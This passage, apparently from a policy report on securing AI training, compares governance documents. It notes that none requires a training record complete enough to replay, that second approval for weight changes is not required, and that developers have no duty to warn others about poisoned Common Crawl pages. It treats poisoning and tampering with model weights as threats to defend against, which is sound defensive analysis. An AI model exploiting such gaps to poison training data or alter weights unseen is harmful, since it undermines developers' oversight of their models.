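They also do not require a training record complete enough for the replay that Banerjee proposes. The coalition's manifest comes closest, but it describes datasets and omits the order of the examples and the rewards from reinforcement learning.

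Of the documents in the table, only the coalition's advice explicitly includes two-person review of training code. None requires a second approval for every change to stored weights, including changes a chief executive orders.

A developer that catches an attack in time also has no clear duty to warn anyone. The first company to find poisoned pages in Common Crawl could remove them from its own data without telling other developers, who might then train on them.
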